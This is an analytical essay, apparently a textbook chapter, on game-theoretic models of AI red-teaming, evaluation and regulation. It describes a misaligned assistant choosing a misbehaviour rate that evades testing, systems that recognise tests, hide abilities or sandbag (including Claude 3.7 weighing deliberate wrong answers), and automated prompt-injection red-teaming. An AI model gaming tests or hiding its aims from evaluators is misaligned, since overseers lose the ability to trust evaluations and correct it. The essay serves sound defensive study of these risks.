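*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a game between a model that writes training examples and a classifier that learns from them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) shows that one version of its attacker–defender game has exactly one equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every reply separately. A neural network cannot do this, because adjusting it to change one reply's probability changes others too.

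### Attacks the model never finds

Even an exact equilibrium gives a guarantee only against the strategies included in the game. If the two-filter game had a third attack that beat either filter 70% of the time, the minimax value would be 70%. A developer whose trained attacker never found that attack would still believe the value was 35%.

Ma and colleagues show how much a defender's measured safety can depend on the attacker. They trained one defender against a fixed attacker until its average toxicity score was −9.65, where anything below zero counts as safe. Against attackers from the Red Teaming Game, the same defender averaged +7.43. Training with MAGIC also left the Qwen model vulnerable to AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack not used in training, which succeeded on 54.7% of requests, down from 75% before training.

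More computing power can bring the attacker closer to the worst possible attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack many defenders while they learned to resist it. This was the largest documented safety training run for a language model. On prompt-injection scenarios from an earlier contest, the model found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6.

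Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved". In their prompt-injection training, the attacker could alter only one tool result or a limited set of files, so the game left out attackers with wider access. The rewards were also typically asymmetric, with the defender earning credit for finishing its task, so the theorems about zero-sum games do not directly apply.

### Payoffs from a judge

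In the safety theorems, a reply is "safe" if the judge model gives it a score of at least zero. If the judge wrongly scores some kind of harmful reply as safe, a defender at an exact equilibrium may still produce such replies, and the attacker has no incentive to look for them.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Before any training, the two teams measured rates of 86.4% and 70.1% on WildJailbreak for the same Qwen model. Wen and colleagues tested a published version of Self-RedTeam with their own judge and measured 25.5% on WildGuardTest, where Liu and colleagues had reported 17.9%. Other test settings may have contributed to these differences. Wen and colleagues used the same judge for training and for most of their tests, which probably favoured MAGIC. However, both methods also lowered attack success rates in tests with judges not used in training,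 so the gains are not just a product of the judge.

Which side seems to be winning a game can also depend on what the payoffs count. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three iterations, but the average rating for how convincing those successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The success rate alone would suggest that the defender was losing.

Payoffs are more trustworthy when a program can check them. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a pharmacy's management software while another repaired it. By the fifth round, the repairs stopped 90% of the attacks. They also checked that the software still worked, because an agent can stop an attack by breaking the software, much as a chatbot can avoid harm by refusing everything. In a second game, the defender wrote rules to block jailbreaks and stopped only 45% of them.

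### Attackers with other goals

Real attackers seldom want exactly what the developer fears. One may want data to sell, and another may want to embarrass the company. The 35% cap holds against both because it limits how often each attack succeeds, whatever the attacker's reason for choosing it. But the cap applies only to the loss in the table. If failures under attack 2 do ten times as much harm as other failures, the developer should recalculate her mix using expected harm.

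The equilibrium also predicts what the attacker will do, and that prediction does depend on his goals. The prediction for the two-filter game is that he will use each attack half the time, which assumes that he cares only about making the filter fail. A developer who trusts this prediction will expect either filter to fail 35% of the time, and may run only X because it is cheaper. But if attack 2 produces data the attacker can sell and attack 1 doesn't, he will use attack 2 every time, and X will fail 60% of the time.

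*Beyond Best Response* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated cyber-defence game on an eight-node network. The defender's payoff was −48.94 against an attacker who always made the best choice for himself. It fell as low as −51.19 against one who chose less carefully, though it was −47.34 against an almost random attacker. A minimax strategy in a zero-sum game prevents such a drop because no attacker can push the defender below the game's value. But when the attacker's best choice is not the worst one for the defender, his mistakes can lower the defender's payoff.

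A defense that protects against every attacker can do worse against a particular attacker than one chosen for him. If the developer knew that attack 2 was the only one she would face, she could run Y alone and fail 20% of the time instead of 35%. To get that improvement safely, she would need to know what the attacker wants, and he may have good reason to hide it.

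## How do the models treat an attacker or an AI system with hidden aims?

When neither side in a game knows the other's aims, each has to guess them and guess what the other side has guessed. Suppose two firms are setting prices and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this endless chain of beliefs with a single lottery.

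In Harsanyi's construction, nature draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that all the players know, called the common prior. Each player sees their own type but not the others', then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. A strategy is a rule that gives the player's action for each type they could be. The players are in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no type of any player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own action.

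Harsanyi also described the lottery as a random draw of players from mixed populations. This description fits attackers well, because a developer faces many of them and could in principle count how many have each aim. It fits an AI system less well, because the developer has only one system. Her prior over its aims describes her uncertainty about what aims training gave it, and she has no population to check that prior against.

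### Two filters and hidden attackers

In the two-filter game, X fails 10% of the time against attack 1 and 60% against attack 2, while Y fails 50% and 20% of the time. Suppose that type 1 attackers only ever use attack 1, because nothing else gets them what they want, and type 2 attackers only use attack 2. The developer can't tell them apart, but she thinks 90% are type 1. Her expected failure rates are:

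- filter X: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%
- filter Y: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%

She should run X. If she is wrong and every attacker is type 2, X will fail 60% of the time. The random mix of filters fails 35% of the time against either type. This is an ex post guarantee, meaning that it holds for each type separately. Compared with X, the mix raises her failure rate by 20 percentage points if her prior is right and lowers it by 25 if every attacker is type 2.

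She can choose X without a precise prior, because X beats the mix whenever more than half of the attackers are type 1. But she needs one to state the expected risk. If the true share of type 1 is 70%, X is still the right filter, though it fails 25% of the time instead of 15%.

Real attackers can also switch. Suppose four in five are flexible: they only want to get past the filter and will use whichever attack works better. The rest are still split 90 to 10 between the fixed types. If the developer always runs X, the flexible attackers will all use attack 2, and X will fail 51% of the time. In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, she goes back to the random mix and 60% of the flexible attackers use attack 2. This makes the two attacks equally common overall, and the failure rate is 35% again. With these numbers, the mix is her best choice when more than about 44% of attackers are flexible. Knowing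 what most attackers wanted last year therefore helps little if most of them can change their methods.

In La Malfa and colleagues' game, the person writing the prompts knows whether the aim is malicious, and the defender doesn't. They require safety against each malicious aim separately, without a prior over aims, and leave a version with a prior to an appendix. Their approach suits harms that nobody would accept at any frequency, but a developer who would accept an occasional failure against one user in a billion would find it too strict.

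### A test that a misaligned system wants to pass

The system under test may also have a hidden type. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that has built a coding assistant and worries that it might deliberately write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The assistant is either aligned and always tries to write secure code, or misaligned and aims to give customers insecure code. The company initially thinks the two types are equally likely.

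If a misaligned assistant misbehaved on a random 1% of requests, the tests would nearly settle the matter, since it would pass all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 attempts. But an assistant that wants to reach customers would do better to misbehave less often. Suppose that it can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier requests, so it misbehaves at the same rate p in both. It passes with probability (1 − p)^1000 and, if it passes, commits 10,000p harmful acts on average. For each misaligned assistant that enters testing, the expected number of harmful acts is the product:

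10,000p × (1 − p)^1000

| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Harmful acts if released | Harmful acts per assistant tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.03% | 74% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives 1 − p = 1,000p, so the product peaks at p = 1/1001. At that value, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing and the product is about 3.7.

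This peak is a worst-case bound on the harm. It needs no prior over rates of misbehaviour, because no rate gives a higher figure. It also applies to an assistant that has no aims and writes insecure code through incompetence. The bound is roughly 0.37 times the number of uses divided by the number of tests, so doubling the tests halves it.

The cap still holds if the assistant misbehaves only on certain kinds of request, provided those requests are as common in the tests as in use. It also requires the company to recognise harmful acts. If the company notices only half of them in testing, the cap doubles to 7.4, and there is no useful cap for a kind of harm it never notices. Kovařík and colleagues make this point by giving the assistant an extra option, which serves its aims but looks harmless to the company. A misaligned assistant would then never truly comply, because pretending to comply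 is just as safe and serves its aims better.

An average of 3.7 harmful acts is hardly reassuring if one is enough to cause a disaster. An assistant that misbehaves about once in 4,200 requests has a 79% chance of passing the tests. If it passes, it has a 91% chance of misbehaving at least once in 10,000 uses, so the overall chance that it passes and then causes a disaster is 72%. Even if the company ran 100,000 tests, ten for every use, the worst-case probability of disaster would still be 3.5%.

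### A procedure and a system that passed it

The cap of 3.7 applies to the testing procedure as a whole, because it averages over every outcome for a misaligned assistant, including rejection. It no longer applies once the company has seen its assistant pass. A misaligned assistant that passes and misbehaves once in 1,001 requests will commit about 10 harmful acts after release. One that misbehaves 1% of the time is very unlikely to pass, but if it does, it will commit about 100.

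To judge an assistant that has passed, the company needs a prior. Aligned assistants always pass in this model, and misaligned ones pass 37% of the time if they misbehave at the rate that maximises harm. With a 50% prior, the probability that an assistant that passed is misaligned is

(0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 27%

| Prior probability of misalignment | Probability after passing | Expected harmful acts after release |
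|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 77% | 7.7 |

The test and its result are the same in every row, but the expected harm differs by a factor of about 200 because the company's beliefs before the test differ. A sceptical regulator could fully accept the cap and still refuse to approve an assistant that the developer considers almost certainly safe.

The rule of three has the same limitation. After 1,000 tests without a failure, it puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but this does not mean that 95% of the systems that pass have a failure rate below 0.3%. That share also depends on which systems enter testing, and if nearly all of them have a failure rate above 0.3%, the same may be true of those that pass.

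The cap also applies to each submission separately. If the company retrains and resubmits an assistant each time it fails, and every version is misaligned and misbehaves at the harm-maximising rate, one will pass after an average of 2.7 attempts. Customers will then suffer the full 10 harmful acts.

### Screening and disciplining

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) had already analysed a similar game in which the developer chooses both the number of tests and the rule for releasing the system. Imperfect recall means that a player forgets earlier moves. This assumption is more natural for software than for people, because a developer can run many fresh copies of a system with no record of what the other copies did. Designers sometimes want a system to forget for other reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical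 system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the system takes either a good or a bad action in each test, and again after release. Only the action after release affects anyone's payoff:

| Outcome | Developer and aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Release, good action | G | −1 |
| Release, bad action | −1 | R |

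G is the benefit of a good action relative to the harm of a bad one, R is how much a misaligned system gains from the bad action, and π is the prior probability of misalignment. Suppose π is 0.2, G is 1 and R is 3. If the developer releases the system untested, an aligned system takes the good action and a misaligned one takes the bad action, so her expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

The developer can do better by screening for misaligned systems. She runs N tests and releases the system only if it takes the good action in all of them. A misaligned system that can't tell tests from use has to choose one probability of good behaviour for both. It will never choose more than R/(R + 1), which is 75% here, because its expected payoff from release would then be 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. Its best choice is N/(N + 1) times this maximum. With ten tests, it behaves well 68% of the time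 and has a 2% chance of passing them all. As the number of tests grows, its chance of passing falls towards zero, and the developer's payoff approaches (1 − π)G, or 0.8, which is what she would get if she knew which systems were aligned and released only those.

She can do better still by tolerating some bad behaviour in the tests. Suppose she runs a very large number of tests and releases any system that behaves well in at least 74% of them. A misaligned system will behave well just often enough to be released, and since it can't tell when the tests are over, it will behave well just as often after release. Chen and colleagues call this disciplining. As she raises the threshold towards 75%, her payoff from a misaligned system approaches 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, and her overall payoff approaches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

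Disciplining beats screening only if R is greater than 1/G. Otherwise, even the best behaviour the developer can get from a misaligned system is too bad to be worth having. If a bad action does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good, G is 0.001, and disciplining is better only if R exceeds 1,000. A developer worried about catastrophe should therefore normally aim to screen.

The payoff of 0.9 also requires that the developer can commit in advance to following her rule. If she can't, and a misaligned system is behaving well 75% of the time, she gains from releasing it even if it falls below the threshold, so her threat to reject it isn't credible. A system that can count on release has no reason to behave well. Without commitment, she can get at most 0.8 in equilibrium, and with these numbers she can reach that with two tests. A misaligned system then behaves well half the time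 and has a 25% chance of passing both tests, but its good and bad actions after release cancel out, so her payoff is the same as with perfect screening.

If the developer can't hide a system's past from it, she can choose the number of tests at random so that it is unsure whether it is still being tested. This works as well as imperfect recall if she can commit to her strategy and run enough tests. If she can't commit, she gets 0.6, the same as from releasing the system untested. A system that remembers every test can tell when it has reached the last possible release point, and a misaligned one will misbehave there. The developer can foresee this, so she will release a system at that point only if she would have released it untested.

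Some of these results hold for every prior π. A misaligned system already knows its own type, so once the developer has fixed her rule, its behaviour depends on R and the number of tests but not on π. Its chance of passing and the condition for disciplining to beat screening therefore don't depend on π either. The size of the benefit does, because perfect screening is worth exactly π more than untested release, which is 0.2 in the example but only 0.01 if 1% of systems are misaligned. A developer who has to pay for the tests needs to know π to decide whether they are worth the money. Without commitment, she also needs it to decide whether a clean result is good enough for release.

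### When the system recognises the test

Both models depend on the system being unable to tell tests from use. If it can always tell, a misaligned coding assistant can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insecure code in all 10,000 uses. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, with software that detected a test and temporarily reduced emissions.

Chen and colleagues proved that screening still works when the system observes clues that partly reveal whether it is being tested, provided that there are enough tests and every clue turns up regularly in them. The proof fails if some clue appears only in real use. If one real request in a hundred contained such a clue, the assistant could pass every test and still commit 100 harmful acts, and running more tests of the same kind would not change this. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) likewise concludes that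 wider coverage in adversarial testing can leave a system's misbehaviour intact but confined to conditions that the tests don't reproduce.

There is evidence that current systems can often tell a test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, on a test in which good biology scores would supposedly prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the test was probably about its ethics and gave correct ones. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a later Anthropic analysis of a model that almost never misbehaved in tests, but whose internal activity indicated that it frequently recognised them as tests. Neither case shows that the model would have behaved worse in real use. An evaluator who wants to quote the cap of 3.7 would still have to show that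 her system could not tell a test from real use, and evidence like this makes that harder.

### Hidden abilities

A system may hide what it can do as well as what it wants. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study both in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They assume that a system can conceal an ability, for example by deliberately failing a problem it can solve, but can't fake an ability it lacks. In their model, the developer tests the system and then decides what to let it do.

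Whether the test helps depends on how systems' ability relates to their aims. If more capable systems share the developer's aims more closely, she can give wider permissions to systems that show more ability. Capable systems then have a reason to show it, and weaker ones can't imitate them. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, she does as well as if she could see every system's type. If more capable systems have worse aims, she will want to restrict those that show their ability, so they will hide it. She can then do no better than give every system the same permissions, which she could do without the test. She can't learn from the test which situation she is in, because capable systems in the second one look like weak ones, so she has to rely on her prior.

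One of their mechanisms needs no prior over aims. A weaker AI sees exactly how a stronger one's aims differ from the developer's and picks the stronger one's rewards from a menu the developer wrote. If the weaker AI picks the wrong item, the stronger one will sometimes take an extreme action that both the developer and the weaker AI dislike. The weaker AI therefore does best by choosing honestly, as long as its own aims differ from the developer's by no more than a known limit, and the stronger AI then does what the developer wants. This guarantee holds ex post, but it requires the weaker AI to diagnose the stronger one perfectly and both to respond to rewards exactly as modeled.

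### Do AI systems maximise payoffs?

Kovařík and colleagues argue that these models can apply to an AI system that doesn't want anything, as long as it behaves as if it did. Volkswagen's software had no desires, but it behaved differently when it detected an emissions test. Some weeds have evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. When researchers in one experiment tried to stop digital organisms from replicating quickly by checking their replication rate in particular test episodes, the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in every other episode. Training could likewise favour AI systems that behave well only where developers look, even if no system reasons about being tested.

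Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand an AI system's preferences. The first takes them literally, as whatever behaviour training has rewarded. The second treats them as just a convenient summary of stable choices. There is some evidence of such stability. GPT models often pass economists' tests of consistent choice, and larger models choose more consistently between pairs of options than smaller ones do. The third treats maximising a payoff as a standard that AI systems will approach as they compete in markets, where others can exploit incoherent choices. This is a prediction about future systems and is little evidence about present ones. Bergemann and colleagues also acknowledge that measured preferences can change with the prompt, so a system's type under the test's instructions may not be its type under a customer's.

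For a worst-case claim, the "as if" reply is enough. An evaluator who wants a bound has to cover systems that behave strategically, whether or not hers is one of them. The reply is less convincing when someone uses the model to predict what a system will do, because the prediction can depend heavily on payoffs that nobody can measure. In Kovařík and colleagues' game, let misbehaving in one use be worth 1 to a misaligned assistant and no release be worth 0. Their formula for its best rate of misbehaviour then gives very different results depending on how it values a use in which it behaves well:

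| Value of behaving well in one use | Best rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% |
| −0.01 | 1.1% | about 1 in 57,000 |

An assistant that slightly likes being in use never misbehaves, because it has too much to lose, while one that slightly dislikes behaving well is almost certain to fail. Chen and colleagues' misaligned system is of the second kind, so its chance of passing falls towards zero as the number of tests increases. The 37% figure applies only at the boundary between the two kinds. The cap of 3.7 harmful acts holds in all three rows because it covers every possible rate of misbehaviour.

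The meaning of "maximising" is also unclear for a player who forgets. A plan that looks best before the game can look worse than another during it, depending on how the player estimates its chance of being in a test and how it weighs its options. Chen and colleagues assume that the system sticks to the plan that was best at the start. They point out that some standard ways of forming beliefs and making decisions lead to that plan, but nobody has shown that real AI systems use them.

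Some researchers would rather wait for evidence that AI systems behave strategically before designing tests around that possibility. Kovařík and colleagues answer that a system gaming its tests might not leave such evidence, and that better tests take time to develop. Others expect developers to solve the problem by making tests indistinguishable from real use, or by reading a system's intentions from its internal activity. Kovařík and colleagues regard both as guesses about future methods, and note that a system could learn to game an internal inspection too. An opposite worry is that a sufficiently advanced system will always recognise a test, so work on better tests creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

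They are also cautious about their own models. In the version with indistinguishable tests, a company can make the harm as small as it likes by running more tests, but a real system may find some harm that the tests can't detect, or some moment when it can be sure that it is in use.

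## How do the models treat a developer who knows more than the evaluator?

A developer usually tests its own system far more than anyone else does, and it can choose which results to publish. Suppose a system fails 1% of probes (individual test requests). It has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 random probes. If the developer runs five such tests, each with new probes, it has a 90% chance of getting at least one with no failures. It can publish that result and omit the others without saying anything false.

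An evaluator who sees only the clean test will apply the rule of three and put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3%. That limit assumes that the developer ran one test. If it ran several and published the best, she should use a higher one:

| Tests run | Chance of a clean one if the system fails 1% of probes | Chance if it fails 3% | Correct 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5% | 3.0% |
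| 5 | 90% | 22% | 4.5% |
| 20 | over 99% | 62% | 5.8% |

The correction is fairly small because a very unsafe system would rarely pass all 100 probes even once in twenty tests. But the evaluator can make it only if she knows how many tests the developer ran and that the probes were random. A developer that picks probes after seeing how the system handles them can get a clean result from almost any system. If the developer published all five tests, the evaluator would see about five failures in 500 probes and could estimate the failure rate directly.

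### Private tests on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures what users like, not safety, but it provides the best-documented case of selective reporting in AI. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants there and made only their preferred one public. The researchers counted 27 private variants tested by Meta between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 tested by Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

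If a developer releases whichever variant scores highest, that score is partly due to luck, as is the score of a red team's best attack. To measure the luck, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

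LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is noise. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise when it keeps the higher score. With intervals of about ±21 points, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

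LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after the release, which gradually reduces the effect of early luck. LMArena estimates that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 private tests once the model has 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested larger gains based on a simulation, but its figures conflict, since one passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants and another gives about 50 for 20. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. I find LMArena's figure of 11 points more believable as an estimate of luck alone.

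The two sides also disagree about access to testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, while LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, which has models on it. LMArena did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labelled "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

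The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public reply missed the main point. LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. But a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored best. The public never sees the other scores, which would help show how good the developer is at building useful models.

Fresh data is also the simplest remedy in a safety test, since luck in earlier private tests doesn't carry over to new probes.

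### When silence gives a developer away

Under some conditions, developers will publish their results without being forced to. Suppose five developers have systems with failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each can prove its own rate or stay silent, but cannot forge a better one. If all five stay silent, customers will assume the average, 3%, so the developers at 1% and 2% will publish. The remaining three average 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. Customers now expect 4.5% from a silent developer, so the developer at 4% also publishes. Only the developer at 5% is left, and customers can infer its rate even if it stays silent.

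Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. It depends on customers knowing that every developer has a result to publish. Suppose that half of all developers never measured their failure rate, and that their systems also average 3%. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer has a bad result or no result, so they expect a rate of about 3.4% from it. Developers with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% publish, while those at 4% and 5% do better by saying nothing.

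Private testing also lets developers hide bad results. Outsiders don't know how many tests a developer ran, so one that reports a pass and hides four failures looks the same as one that ran a single test and passed it. If developers had to register each test before running it, outsiders would notice missing results and would again suspect that they were bad.

Unravelling can also stop when publishing a result would harm the developer, for example by revealing trade secrets to competitors. Customers then can't tell whether a silent developer is protecting a secret or hiding a bad result. Unravelling also fails when good results are easy to fake. *Ecosystem*, another chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, warns that if raising a benchmark score is much easier than improving the model, good and bad developers will publish similar scores and buyers will learn nothing from them. The chapter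 adds that developers facing a regulator may want to score badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so a low score on those tests is weak evidence of safety.

### Choosing the test instead of the result

A developer that has to publish every result can still influence the evaluator by choosing which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In a persuasion game, the developer designs the test in advance and commits to publishing the result whatever it is, whereas in a disclosure game it already has the evidence and decides whether to show it.

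Suppose the developer and a regulator both think that a system has a 60% chance of being safe. A safe system never fails a probe, and an unsafe one fails 1% of them. The regulator will approve the system only if she is at least 80% sure that it is safe, so she refuses if there is no test but would approve it 60% of the time after a perfect one.

The developer can do better with a short test. If it runs 98 probes, a safe system always passes and an unsafe one passes 37% of the time. After a clean result, the probability that the system is safe is

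0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.37) = 80%

The regulator therefore approves the system whenever it passes, which happens 75% of the time. One in five of the systems she approves is unsafe. She knows this, so nobody has deceived her. But she is indifferent between approving and refusing a system with an 80% chance of being safe, so on average she is no better off than if she had refused every system without a test.

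The evaluator can change this by moving first. If she announces that she will accept no test shorter than 459 probes, an unsafe system will pass only 1% of the time, and a clean result will make her over 99% sure that the system is safe. The developer's best test also depends on her prior. If she started out only 30% sure that the system was safe, the developer would have to run 223 probes to persuade her.

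The commitment to publish is essential. A regulator would not approve a system because of one clean test if it knew the developer could repeat the 98-probe test in private until the result was clean.

### Tests the developer cannot see in advance

A regulator who designs the test herself faces a different problem if the developer knows about risks she has never thought of. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer who each know of only some of the tasks that matter to society. The evaluator first announces how she will score the system, the developer trains it to get the highest expected score, and she then runs the test. She wants the system to do well on all tasks, weighted by their social relevance μ, which could be how often each one comes up in real use.

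Suppose three areas of safety matter equally: hacking, biology and self-harm. The evaluator has test tasks only for hacking and biology, but the developer knows that self-harm matters too. The developer has a fixed training budget, and the system's score in each area is the square root of the share of the budget spent there.

| What the developer expects | Hacking | Biology | Self-harm | Average |
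|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published test on hacking and biology | 71% | 71% | 0% | 47% |
| One secret task, equally likely to come from any area | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| One secret task, with chances of 40%, 40% and 20% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 56% |

With a published test, the developer spends nothing on self-harm. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can avoid this problem in general. Whenever the evaluator doesn't know about some tasks, those tasks may matter so much that the developer's best response to the test is not the best system for society.

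If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer has to guess what the collection contains. In the second row, the developer spends a third of its budget on self-harm, even though she has no such task and couldn't have written one. It does this only because it mistakenly believes she might have one. If it learned the truth, it would return to the allocation in the first row.

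Let π̃ be the developer's belief about which task will come up. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss, compared with the best possible system, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest possible difference between two systems on any single task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the third row, the differences are 0.067, 0.067 and 0.133, so TV is about 0.13. If B is 1, the loss is at most 53 percentage points.

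The actual loss is about 2 points, so the bound is very loose here. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is useful only when TV is below one quarter. The evaluator can't calculate the bound because she doesn't know what the developer believes. Since the model concerns average performance under μ, it gives little weight to a rare catastrophe unless the task's score or weight reflects the harm.

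A score based on one task is also very noisy. If the evaluator uses k tasks, the variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, but she reveals k tasks every time she publishes the results. The developer gradually learns what she tests and what she doesn't. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that starts with an accurate picture of what matters to society and updates it after each round. After t rounds, the bound on the loss is

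4B × kt / (kt + number of tasks in existence)

If there are 400 tasks and eight are revealed each week, this bound exceeds B after 17 weeks and so becomes useless. If one task is revealed each week, the bound stays useful for about two and a half years.

The evaluator can counteract the leak by learning from user complaints and audits which areas she has neglected, and shifting her tests towards them. If she keeps doing this, the developer's growing knowledge of her tests does less harm, because the tests move closer to what society needs.

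Truong and colleagues simulated the game with data from MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. They fitted a model with eight underlying skills to the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions, then drew a pool of 400 questions. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of these, which covered four of the skills. With a fixed, published test, the developer neglected the other four skills however many questions she used. With a random test, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample questions trained a nearly ideal system.

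Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew steadily, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many questions and updating the test slowly, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default. No real developer took part, so the experiment shows only how the model behaves with a realistic set of questions. They also acknowledge that a private test is harder for outsiders to audit.

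### Making the developer bet on its own system

A regulator can use a developer's private knowledge without learning it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), by Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan and colleagues, studies a regulator facing a drug company that must pay for its own trial. The same idea applies to AI. The developer pays a fee to have its system tested and receives a licence to sell the system if it passes.

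Suppose the fee is 10, the licence is worth 200, and unsafe systems pass at most 5% of the time. A developer with an unsafe system then has an expected profit of at most 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0, so it has no reason to apply. If safe systems pass 80% of the time, a developer with a safe system has an expected profit of 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. A test of 299 probes with no failures allowed would give roughly these pass rates if unsafe systems fail 1% of probes and safe ones fail 0.07%.

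In general, the pass rate for unsafe systems must not exceed the fee divided by the value of the licence. If the fee stays the same, the test therefore has to become stricter as the market grows. If the licence were worth 2,000, the same test would give a developer with an unsafe system an expected profit of 90. The regulator would have to raise the fee to 100 or cut the pass rate to 0.5%. She must also charge for every attempt. At the original licence value, a developer who could take the test five times for a single fee would have a 23% chance of passing at least once with an unsafe system, and an expected profit of 35.

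This is an ex post guarantee, so the regulator needs no prior over developers. But it assumes that developers know whether their systems are safe. The fee deters a developer that knows its system is unsafe, but one that thinks there is a 10% chance its system is safe expects a profit of 15 and will apply. If all applicants were like this and their beliefs were accurate, 36% of the systems that passed would be unsafe.

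### Rules that a mixture can satisfy

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which safety rules a regulator can enforce in this way. She wants every provider that obeys the rule to enter the market and every other provider to stay out. She sees only test results, so the paper represents each system by its evidence distribution, the probability of each possible result. A licence pays the provider an amount that depends on the result, up to a fixed maximum. The regulator may offer a menu of licences for the same entry fee.

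The theorem is that a menu with both properties exists exactly when the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means, roughly, that borderline cases count as breaking the rule. Researchers in imprecise probability call such a set a credal set.

In the earlier game, filter X has a worst-case risk of 60% and filter Y has 50%, but the random mixture of the two has only 35%. If the rule requires a worst-case risk below 40%, the mixture complies, while X and Y do not. Suppose the regulator tests with a fixed mix of attacks. Under any licence she offers, the mixture's expected payment is then a weighted average of what X and Y would expect to receive, so if the mixture can expect a profit, X or Y can too. She therefore has to let in a provider that breaks the rule or keep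 out one that complies.

This can't happen when the set is closed and convex, because a flat boundary can then always separate a distribution outside the set from everything inside it. The regulator can turn that boundary into a licence that pays well for distributions on one side and badly for those on the other.

Worst-case rules often don't meet the theorem's convexity condition. A system breaks such a rule if it fails too often under any one attack, so the set of prohibited distributions is a union of convex sets, which is often not convex. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues give the example of rules about a model's accuracy on the group of people it serves worst. A limit on average failure under a fixed distribution of attacks does meet the condition, because mixing systems whose averages are too high always gives another average that is too high. A regulator who wants a worst-case rule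 can meet the condition by also prohibiting every mixture of prohibited systems. In the filter example, she would then reject the 35% system, even though it is safer than either filter alone.

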